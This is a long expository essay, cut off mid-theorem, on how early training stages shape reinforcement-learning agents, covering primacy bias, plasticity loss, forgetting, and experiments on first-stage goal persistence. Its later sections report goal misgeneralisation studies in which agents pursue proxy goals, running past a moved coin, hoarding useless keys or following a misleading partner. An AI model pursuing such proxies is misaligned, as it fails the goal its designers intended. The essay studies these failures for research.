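Many agents get more out of each experience by storing it in a replay buffer and training on random samples. This favours old experience, which has had more chances to be drawn. If an agent keeps everything and draws one sample per step, then over a million steps it will draw experience number 1,000 about seven times on average, and number 500,000 less than once. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) named the resulting danger primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

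Their first experiment took this to an extreme. A simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the researchers then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Normal training followed, but after almost a million new steps the robot still hadn't recovered.

Nobody would train a robot this way in practice, so the second experiment used a less extreme schedule of nine updates per step from the beginning. This agent also did badly. But when Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, the new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible, which showed that the failed agent had collected adequate data but couldn't learn from it.

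Their remedy was to give the last layers of the network new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. For the robot they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps. Performance collapsed after each reset, then recovered within a few thousand steps and often went higher than before. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, with the best settings for each method:

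| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari video games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | 569 | 762 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap for SAC but not for the other two. The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per step, and at 32 updates they more than doubled SAC's score. Emptying the buffer at each reset did a lot of harm, so the agent's knowledge evidently survived in the stored experience. This also suggests a limit to the method, because a new network may well relearn a bad strategy if the buffer records little else.

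### Overfitting or runaway estimates

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the heavy-priming experiment on a simpler task and found that the agent's value estimates started out reasonable and then diverged, even for the experiences it trained on. Rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no action could be worth more than 100. An overfitted agent should at least have accurate estimates for its training experiences, so the heavy-priming result seems to involve more than a bad habit that the robot could not unlearn.

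Hussing and colleagues trace the divergence to actions the agent had never tried. An overestimate of one such action's value enters the target, the network raises its other estimates to match, and the optimiser's momentum keeps them rising. When they penalised the agent for straying from recorded actions during priming, the divergence shrank but didn't disappear.

Many runs recovered, but others got stuck. Those that recovered took longer to start learning the more priming they had received, because the agent first had to unlearn its inflated estimates. A small change to the network, rescaling the value estimator's internal features to a fixed length, let agents start learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates, with no resets.

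In ordinary training with many updates per step, the value estimates diverged at arbitrary times, not only early. Heavy priming is therefore weak evidence that early *strategies* last, because what lasted was mostly a numerical fault in the value estimator, the part of the agent that judges actions. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly found, by giving fresh weights to either the value estimator or the policy, that the value estimator was the main cause of slow learning.

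### Features left over from earlier data

An early stage can leave damage that training scores don't reveal. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) began with an image classifier to rule out effects of exploration. For the first 1,000 passes they altered the data, for example by starting with wrong labels and gradually correcting them. The next 1,500 passes used the full, correct dataset. Final accuracy on the training images was almost the same as without the alteration, but accuracy on new images stayed considerably lower.

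Their explanation is that a network reuses old features if these are good enough for the new data, even when better ones exist. To test this, they measured how well the features from the first stage could support the final task. Features that supported only about 30% accuracy did little harm, whereas features that supported about 60% caused a marked drop in performance. This agrees with the finding of Achille and colleagues that networks recover fully from scrambled labels. The result is a concern for curricula because an easy stage is supposed to produce features relevant to the target task, and later training may keep relevant features that are not quite right.

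The remedy is distillation, which trains a network with new random weights to copy the old network's outputs. In the image experiment, a student trained only on the damaged teacher's answers for the training images matched the accuracy of an undamaged network. Igl and colleagues then repeated distillation throughout reinforcement learning. Agents improved in mazes of up to four rooms and, on average, on unseen levels of six video games. In the game *Climber*, scores rose on new levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if distillation repairs the features without changing the behaviour. Because the student copies the teacher's behaviour, distillation does not correct a wrong strategy.

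### Losing the capacity to learn

Long training can also reduce plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. The standard algorithm PPO did well until the first change, then worse after each one. Even when the friction never changed, the ant's performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every episode. By then, most of the network's units had become dormant and its weights had kept growing.

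Adding a penalty on large weights and a procedure called continual backpropagation kept the ants learning. Continual backpropagation keeps giving new random weights to a tiny share of little-used units. The results, from 30 runs on the fixed floor and 100 on the changing one, are solid evidence that a standard agent can lose both a good strategy and the ability to relearn it, even when the task doesn't change.

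Researchers agree less about what causes plasticity loss, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends general methods such as layer normalisation, but Dohare and colleagues found that some popular methods, including normalisation, made the loss worse. The term may cover several different faults.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links the loss of the ability to learn new features to the effective learning rate, roughly the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Keeping this rate from falling too far preserves more of this ability, and raising the rate again can restore it. If that is right, changing a training setting could reverse much of the damage that looks permanent.

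*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) adds that plasticity depends on the kind of experience in the early stage. The experiment compared pairs of copies of a language model, matched in their outputs and number of rewards. In each pair, only one copy's answers determined its rewards. The copies that had controlled their rewards learned a later task faster, even on versions of it where they started behind. This advantage was not visible in their answers before the new task.

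### Skills that later training erases

Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite outcome, in which later training destroys an earlier ability. It is a separate problem from lost plasticity. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing the network's units reduced the loss of plasticity but didn't stop new learning from interfering with old.

Forgetting can ruin a curriculum when an agent must learn a new skill before it can use an old one. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), a robot that could already pick up objects had to open a drawer to reach them. It lost its skill with objects before it learned to open the drawer, and then struggled to regain it. Training on the drawer changed weights that both skills used, and the robot could not practise with objects while the drawer stayed shut.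 The reverse curriculum of Florensa and colleagues replays earlier starts to prevent this kind of forgetting. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) reports that exploratory skills can also be lost, and counters this by giving the agent snapshots of its old behaviour.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, produced both blocking and forgetting in one small network. It first learned to recognise handwritten digits from a lopsided dataset, in which the frequency of the $i$-th most common digit was proportional to $i^{-1.2}$. The commonest digit thus made up 41% of the images and the rarest 2.6%. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward of 1 for naming the right digit. The researchers tracked coverage, the share of test images that the network gets right at least once in $k$ tries. If $q$ is the chance of success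 on one try, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

When the second stage used mostly common digits, or all digits equally, coverage fell. The network mainly became more reliable on what it already did well. Average accuracy can rise even as coverage falls. Suppose training raises accuracy on an easy problem from 50% to 90% and lowers accuracy on a hard one from 5% to 1%. The average rises from 27.5% to 45.5%, but the chance of solving the hard problem within 50 tries drops from 92% to 39%.

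When the second stage used mostly rare digits, coverage improved at first but then fell too, because the error on common digits rose steadily. Networks that started the second stage with random weights showed no loss of coverage on any of the three datasets, so the loss depended on the first stage. A more lopsided first stage also delayed learning of the rare digits. Nguyen and colleagues report both effects in language models trained on reasoning problems.

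### When to expect blocking and when forgetting

A simple model shows why a strategy learned in one early stage can both block later learning and vanish. An agent chooses between left and right in two situations, an old one where the correct choice is right and a new one where it is left. The agent represents each situation as a unit-length feature vector, and the overlap $\rho$ between the two vectors runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Starting from zero weights, the agent trains on the old situation until it chooses correctly 95% of the time, then trains only on the new one until it reaches 95% there.

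| Overlap $\rho$ | Correct in the new situation when its training starts | Correct in the old situation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 11% |

More overlap makes the early habit a bigger obstacle at first, and later training then erases more of it. If "right" were the correct action in both situations, overlap would help instead. At $\rho=0.5$, the agent would start the new situation at 82% and finish the old one at 98%. The effect of overlap therefore depends on whether the tasks require the same action where their features overlap, and general similarity is a poor guide to that. Graham (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared pairs of route-finding tasks in a hundred trials and found no significant effect of similarity alone on forgetting. But her agents stored a separate value for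 each situation and action, so they could not show interference through shared features.

In the model, replaying old data removes the forgetting as long as $\rho$ is below 1, because some set of weights is then 95% correct in both situations. Without replay, an agent keeps practising an old skill only if its new behaviour still takes it to places where it needs that skill.

Exploration matters most while the early habit is strong. At an overlap of 0.9 the agent tries the correct action about once in 16 attempts, which is enough to learn from. If early training had made the habit near-certain, the agent might not try the correct action before the run ended.

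Forgetting also depends on how far later training moves the policy. In language models, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it trains on the current model's own answers, and so tends to settle on a solution close to the old one. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to this self-produced data, not to an explicit penalty for moving away from the old model. But a solution close to the old policy preserves its flaws as well as its skills, so staying close to it could also make an early strategy harder to replace.

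### Three explanations of a stuck agent

An agent whose score has stopped rising may have lost the ability to learn. It may never encounter anything better than what it already does. Or it may have found an unintended strategy that earns nearly as much as the intended one. All three problems produce the same flat curve but need different remedies.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, devised a test for the ability to learn. They freeze the last layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of new random layers, one of which they subtract:

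$$h_\theta(x)+h_{\theta_1'}(x)-h_{\theta_2'}(x)$$

At first the copies cancel, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Training then changes only $\theta_1'$ among these layers, which gives the agent fresh weights without disturbing its behavior or observations. If the agent improves while an unmodified copy of it does not, its old weights were preventing improvement.

In the video game *Phoenix*, an agent injected with fresh weights reached double the final score of an untreated agent. In *Assault*, the injection made no difference. The researchers inspected the game and found that a new phase begins at a score of around 2,800 and requires an action that was useless until then. The agent had succeeded without that action and had no reason to try it, so they attribute the plateau to a lack of exploration. The injection result alone wouldn't have established this, because fresh weights would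 also fail to dislodge a strategy that earned high rewards.

If adding random actions doesn't help an agent, that is only weak evidence that poor exploration isn't the problem. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) points out that in tasks like the corridor, the expected learning time can double with each extra step for an agent that doesn't plan its exploration. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes an agent trapped in poor policies, where changing the rate of random actions made barely any difference. For language models on hard reasoning problems, *POPE* (2026) found that standard ways of encouraging exploration made few problems solvable and caused the randomness of the output to go out of control.

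A better test is to supply the missing experience, by starting the agent beyond the obstacle or adding successful episodes to its buffer. It helps to know first what the agent has already found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides regret into two parts:

$$\text{regret}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{best}}-R_{\text{known}})}_{\text{exploration gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{known}}-R_{\text{agent}})}_{\text{exploitation gap}}$$

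Here $R_{\text{known}}$ is the highest return achievable using only what the agent has discovered. Suppose the best possible return is 10 and the agent gets 3. If its discoveries would allow 9, it has explored well but failed to learn. If they would allow only 3, it hasn't explored enough. Nikishin and colleagues made a similar check by hand on an agent that had to swing up a pole. The agent was earning almost nothing, although about 2% of the episodes in its buffer reached the goal, and resets fixed the problem.

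Together, the tests should give different results for the three explanations:

| Test | Cannot learn | Does not explore | Well-paid wrong strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare its return with the best possible | Far below | Far below | Close |
| Inject fresh weights | Improves | No change | No change |
| Train a new agent on its stored data | Improves | Stays poor | Probably finds the same strategy |
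| Supply episodes of the intended behaviour | Little or slow change | Improves | Little reason to switch |

The last column is a prediction, because the injection experiments did not test such a strategy separately. Injection can also fail to identify an agent that cannot learn, because it preserves the old predictions, which the new weights must first correct if they have diverged. Training a new agent on the stored data avoids this. If a strategy really does earn high reward, changing it requires different rewards or levels, because more training of the same kind will probably reinforce it.

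### How long an easy stage should last

In the model of left and right, lengthening the easy stage protects the old skill but also entrenches the old habit. Suppose the overlap is 0.5 and early training continues until the agent acts correctly 99.8% of the time in the old situation instead of 95%. After the new training, it still acts correctly in the old situation 95% of the time, compared with 68% after the shorter easy stage. But it starts the new situation with a 5% chance of trying the correct action, compared with 18% after the shorter stage.

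Experiments don't give a standard length of training after which networks lose plasticity. In *Phoenix*, plasticity injections at different times suggest that the agent lost plasticity after about 25 million frames, while in *Space Invaders* the effects appeared only around 100 million. Dohare and colleagues trained an image classifier on five classes and then added five more at a time. It did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes up to about 40 classes, but was 5% less accurate by 100. According to the survey of plasticity loss, nobody can yet predict which environments will cause severe loss.

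A designer therefore has to measure when the easy stage has lasted long enough. One way is to save copies of the agent at intervals during that stage, train each copy briefly on the target task, and compare it with a new agent given the same training. The easy stage can end when later copies no longer learn the target task faster than earlier ones. The agent's score on the easy task can't replace this test, since the matched language models gave the same answers but still learned at different speeds. After the switch to the target task, the designer should keep some easy episodes in training until the agent regularly reaches the situations from the easy stage on its own.

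If trial runs require too many resources, a success rate of about 90% is a reasonable place to stop, which is also the upper limit Florensa and colleagues used for their starts and goals. An agent learning a single logistic choice by gradient ascent takes about eight times as long to reach 99% as to reach 90%, and it then tries the alternative a tenth as often as it did at 90%.

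## Agents trained on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026) gave trained maze agents a choice similar to the mouse's choice between the cheese and the bare corner in the thought experiment. Their study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, published in May, is the most direct test so far of whether a goal learned in one training stage persists through the next.

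### One object at a time

The agents learned to cross an 8-by-8 grid of random walls, which they saw as a small colour picture. Each maze held one goal object. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step brought a penalty of 0.1. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The maze changed in every episode, but the goal kept the same colour and shape for a stage of 3 million steps.

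Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a different goal, with one goal for every combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents. The main findings come from these 96 agents and the original 12. Another 190 runs included distractors (objects that earn no reward), bringing the total to 298.

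In the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal, and ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. The 108 agents had never met two objects at once, so they had not been trained to choose one over another.

### What the agents preferred

The agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent picks one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's favourite 89.73% of the time. It therefore makes sense to say that these agents have preferences, in the behavioural sense used for the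 mouse.

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as being red, shows how much an agent values that feature. After one stage of training, shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

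Features of the first goal kept much of their value after the second stage. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared those whose first goal had a certain feature that the second lacked with agents whose training was the same except for that feature. The first group valued the feature much more. This is good evidence that the first stage had a lasting effect on which features the agents valued, but not that they preferred the old goal to the new one.

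The second stage also did not penalize the agents' lasting preference for blue diamonds. Its mazes contained only a red cross, so an agent could keep the preference without losing reward. In the terms of the earlier theory, the target objective is flat with respect to that preference.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more in the second stage and learned less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on a red cross. The order of the goals made a considerable difference in such cases, but little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

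### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's model of these effects, which they call latent policy gradients, simulates training on ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Let $\phi$ be a list of an object's features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v = \phi\cdot S\,w$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers that change in training. The matrix $S$ stays fixed. It sets how strongly each feature drives learning, and how far training on one feature spills over to another.

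In a maze with one object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

and otherwise reaches nothing. Each stage of training climbs the objective

$$J = P + \tau\,H(P), \qquad H(P) = -P\ln P-(1-P)\ln(1-P)$$

The entropy term $H$ is largest at $P = 0.5$, so it stops the agent from becoming certain, and $\tau$ sets its strength. Since $H'(P) = \ln\frac{1-P}{P} = -v$, the slope of the objective is

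$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\;P(1-P)\;S^\top\phi$$

Every step therefore goes along the single direction $S^\top\phi$, and the steps stop only when $v = 1/\tau$, the target value. If training starts from $w_{\text{old}}$, it must end at $w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,S^\top\phi$ for some number $\alpha$. Setting the value of the goal there equal to $1/\tau$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot S\,w_{\text{old}}}{\|S^\top\phi\|^2}\;S^\top\phi$$

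Geometrically, this is a projection. The settings of $w$ that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves $w$ to the nearest point on it. Any part of $w$ that the new goal doesn't involve keeps its value from the previous stage.

The rule closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns about a new signal only to the extent that the signals it already knows fail to predict the reward. For instance, an animal that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

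### A red cross, then a red diamond

The rule is easiest to follow if all features have equal weight and don't spill over, so that $S$ drops out. Each stage then adds half of the gap between the goal's current value and the target value to the colour, and the other half to the shape. Suppose all values start at zero and the target value is 4, at which the agent reaches a lone goal 98% of the time.

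Training on a red cross closes a gap of 4 by raising the values of red and cross to 2 each. A red diamond is then already worth 2 because it is red, so when it becomes the goal, the gap is only 2, and red and diamond gain 1 each. Red ends at 3, cross at 2 and diamond at 1. The red cross is now worth 5 and the red diamond 4, so in a maze with both, the agent would go to the red cross, its old goal, in about 73% of episodes.

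The table compares this with other ways to train. It is an idealised calculation, not a result from trained agents.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Both goals, mixed together | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4 | 4 |
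| Red cross, then red diamond with red cross as distractor | 2.3 | −1.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Red diamond with red cross as distractor, no first stage | 1.6 | −1.6 | 3.1 | 0 | 4.7 |

An agent trained only on the red diamond values it at 4 and the red cross at 2. Training on the cross before the diamond reverses this preference. An agent trained on both goals, in either order, prefers the one it learned first. The second stage raises the value of red, which adds as much to the old goal as to the new one, so the old goal ends up ahead without further training on it.

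The new feature is learned slowly here because red already supplies half of the target value. This resembles gradient starvation, where learning an easy cue leaves too little error for learning a second one. Brown and Young also see a link to lost plasticity, but the slow learning in this calculation doesn't depend on it, since the simulated agent can learn as well in the second stage as in the first.

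Real features don't have equal weight. When Brown and Young fitted the model to all 298 agents, the cross was about twice as influential as red and two and a half times as influential as the diamond, and the target value was only about 1.4. With those numbers, the same formula predicts that agents choosing between the two objects will follow the old goal 73% of the time if the red cross comes first, and 61% if the red diamond does. These percentages are still calculations, but they suggest that the flip doesn't depend on assuming equal weights.

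### When the old goal becomes a distractor

The result changes if the second stage shows the old object alongside the new one and doesn't reward it. The simulated agent now has three possible outcomes, the goal, the distractor or nothing, with probabilities $P_g$, $P_d$ and $P_0$. Apart from a positive factor that shrinks to zero as $P_g$ reaches its target of 98%, the slope is

$$(1-P_g)\,S^\top\phi_g \;-\; P_d\,S^\top\phi_d$$

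The first term raises the features of the goal. The second lowers the features of the distractor, and it is strong when the agent often goes for the distractor.

After training on the red cross, the agent at first goes to the cross in 87% of the new mazes and to the diamond in 12%. The value of diamond therefore rises quickly while the value of cross falls. The value of red hardly changes because both objects are red, so the two terms that affect it nearly cancel. By the end, a red cross has a value of 1.3 and a red diamond 5.6, so the agent would choose the old goal in only about 1.4% of mazes that contain both.

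The first stage still affects the agent's behavior. An agent trained with the distractor from the start would choose the red cross in 0.9% of such mazes, nearly the same rate as the two-stage agent. But if a red cross were the only object in the maze, the two-stage agent would go to it 79% of the time and the other 50%. The second stage has corrected the choice between the two objects, and the agents differ only in mazes unlike those they trained in.

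The calculation probably overstates how quickly real agents would change. In Brown and Young's mazes, a distractor doesn't affect reward, so an agent that visits it on the way to the goal loses reward only because of the extra steps, but the calculation treats every visit to the distractor as a failure to reach the goal.

### How much of this is due to order

Brown and Young compared their model with two simpler ones. The first trains on all of an agent's goals at once, ignoring their order, and the second uses only the last stage. The error below is the average KL divergence between the predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

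| Model | Error on all agents | Error on two-stage agents, after fitting on one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Assumes every outcome is equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's preferences depended mostly on which goals it had trained on, and only a little on which came first. Predictions of those preferences became much worse when they left out the first stage, but barely changed when they ignored the order. The evidence is therefore strong for persistence but much weaker for path dependence.

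However, the averages hide some of the effect of order. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis, 48 had two goals with nothing in common. The idealised calculation gives these agents the same values in either order. For example, after training on a red cross and a blue diamond, all four features are worth 2. Another eight agents trained on the same goal twice. Order could matter much only for the other 40, and many of their test pairs don't involve the features concerned. Brown and Young also concede that their model may not fully capture how order works. Its error is well above 0.125, the lowest that any model of this kind could reach.

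### One run per agent

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and argue that the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. That is fair for the averages but not for individual cases such as the blue diamond. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that chance alone can decide what an agent prefers. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's first weights and the training mazes. When offered a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

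Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to the image's colour channels. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. Agents that relied on green would favour the green line. The researchers also found rare preferences. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experiment with 100 runs would have only an 18% chance of including a case that rare.

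They also noticed that a competent agent heading for one object stepped on the location of a second, invisible object about 20% of the time. Their mazes were smaller than Brown and Young's, and both studies counted whichever object the agent reached first, so some of the apparent choices of the old goal may have been accidents. Such accidents can't explain the difference between agents with and without a particular first goal, however, because both groups took the same test.

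All the agents in the sequential experiment used the same type of network and learning algorithm (PPO) in one kind of maze. The preference for shapes over colours may well be specific to such networks. Nobody seems to have published a replication with other agents or longer sequences of goals.

### Goals that alternate

The closest comparison is a small informal experiment, *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post*, in which the goal alternated between two keys. The agent, a network with a few layers of 128 units, moved around a 4-by-4 grid that always held one blue key, one purple key and one key of another colour. The blue key earned a reward close to 1 in some phases and the purple key did in the rest, while the other two keys earned 0.1 each. Each phase lasted about 250,000 steps, less than a tenth of the length of a stage in Brown and Young's study.

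By the end of most phases, the agent's return on the current goal was between 0.9 and 0.95. Its return on the other goal had dropped by the time that goal came back, so its preference had changed. The pattern was similar for all ten random seeds. At the start of training, the agent needed longer than one phase to reach 0.9, so it couldn't have learned either task from scratch in a single phase. Something useful to both goals must have carried over, probably the ability to move around and avoid the obstacle.

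These results are compatible with the maze study. Both keys were present in every episode, so an agent that went for the old one lost about 0.9 of reward each time, whereas in most of the maze runs the old preference didn't reduce reward. The experimenter also needed weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero, to get good returns on both goals, and the weight decay may have helped erase old preferences.

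The maze agents also practised navigation in both stages, so they avoided the loss of skills that *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* describes. They could therefore still act competently on their old preferences.

### From a red cross to any cross

A red cross and a red diamond are two different goals of about equal difficulty, whereas a curriculum has one true goal throughout, and its easy stage only makes that goal easier to reach or recognise. Suppose the true goal is to reach any cross, and the cross is always red in the easy stage but equally often red, blue or black in the target task. "Go to red things" is then a proxy goal that works perfectly in the easy stage.

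In Brown and Young's model, the easy stage does not affect the agent's final values in this case. With equal weights and a target value of 4, the easy stage again leaves red and cross at 2 each. Training on crosses of all three colours then brings cross to 3 and each colour to 1. An agent that skips the easy stage ends with the same values. The easy stage changes the weights only in the direction of a red cross. Red crosses are still part of the target task, so the later training determines the weights in that direction wherever they start.

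If the final stage drops the red crosses and uses only blue and black ones, red keeps its value of 2, whereas it would be 0 without the easy stage. The agent would then go to a lone red ring 88% of the time instead of 50%. In the model, an early preference survives training to convergence only if the last stage leaves out the easy cases. Real agents probably don't follow this rule so exactly, since Ash and Adams's warm-started image classifiers ended up worse on new images even though their final stage included all the early data.

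An experiment could test this with the same mazes. One group of agents would train first on red crosses and then on crosses of every colour, with red left out of the second stage for half of the agents. A second group would train only on the target task, for as many steps as the first group spent on it. A third would get the same mazes as the first in shuffled order, to separate the effect of order from that of extra practice. The experimenter would also vary how often a red object of another shape appears as a distractor, since such mazes are distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal reduces reward. Each condition would need dozens of random seeds.

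The test would be the same as the one for the mouse, with a blue cross in place of the cheese and a red ring in place of the corner. It would also have to rule out incompetence, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does by also measuring performance on levels where the proxy and the true goal agree, and success at the proxy goal itself. In one of its games, agents collect keys to open chests, and the levels that distinguish the two goals never have more than three chests within reach. An agent that carries more than three keys in those levels is probably pursuing keys for their own sake.

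The easy goal would count as having persisted if agents from the curriculum chose the red ring more often than agents in either control group and the gap didn't shrink with further training.

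## Goal misgeneralisation when telling situations are rare

In most of the mazes that Brown and Young used, an old preference did not reduce the agent's reward, so training did not select against it. Target tasks usually contain some distinguishing levels, where pursuing a proxy goal reduces reward, but there may be only a few. Researchers have used proofs and experiments to study how many distinguishing levels are needed to prevent or correct a proxy goal.

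Easy stages tend to contain fewer telling situations than the full task. Designers make levels easier by removing distance, obstacles and surprises, and features that vary separately in the full task then become correlated. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world where shorter episodes had this effect. The agent earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed a monster on contact. Monsters were almost always present for the first 25 steps, but after that trained agents had often destroyed them all, which made shields useless. Agents trained on 25-step episodes had rarely experienced this, and when they played for 200 steps they kept collecting shields and got fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on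 200-step episodes.

A training aid can have the same effect. In another of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and in training a partner that knew the order often went ahead. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the reward it was losing.

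Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system can achieve the intended goal in the new setting with at most a little extra tuning, a condition the usual definition lacks. When they flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map, which they count as a failure of capability.

### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it could not rely on memorised routes. When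 the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues didn't test shares between zero and 2%. They also calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would reach it by accident. Even the agents that had never trained with a displaced coin missed it less often than such a policy would, so the coin probably had some influence on them.

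"Move right" and "go to the wall" both describe what the agent did in training. To distinguish them, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent walked through it all 114 times it reached it. But the agent's value estimator, which predicts future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent's policy and value estimator had therefore learned different proxies for the coin, and the coin's presence in an image made no discernible difference to the estimates.

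In a maze experiment like the one with the mouse, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Agents trained on larger regions were better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Curricula that move a goal outwards gradually may have the same problem, but the experiment didn't test this because each agent trained on only one region size.

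### Why agents learn the proxy

The keys-and-chests experiment shows how an agent can come to value something that is only a means to its reward. The agent moves through a maze, collects keys, and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

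Langosco and colleagues suggest two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the true goal. The proxy may depend on features that are simpler or that the network favours for other reasons, as in the simplicity bias found in supervised learning. It may also be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often. For example, an agent that has to pick up a key before it can open a chest gets more practice with keys, and in training each key was a good predictor of reward. An easy stage makes a simple rule even easier to learn by removing the exceptions to it.

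### When a proxy passes as near-optimal

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how rare distinguishing levels must be for a proxy to escape notice. Their paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, defines two kinds of level:

- In a **non-distinguishing** level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.
- In a **$C$-distinguishing** level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible.

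A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. So is any maze where walls seal off the cheese, because every policy earns zero there.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share after training, with all the other levels non-distinguishing. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the very best policy, so suppose that it can stop at any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Write $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average true return of policy $\pi$ over levels drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$. The theorem is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after training and satisfies both

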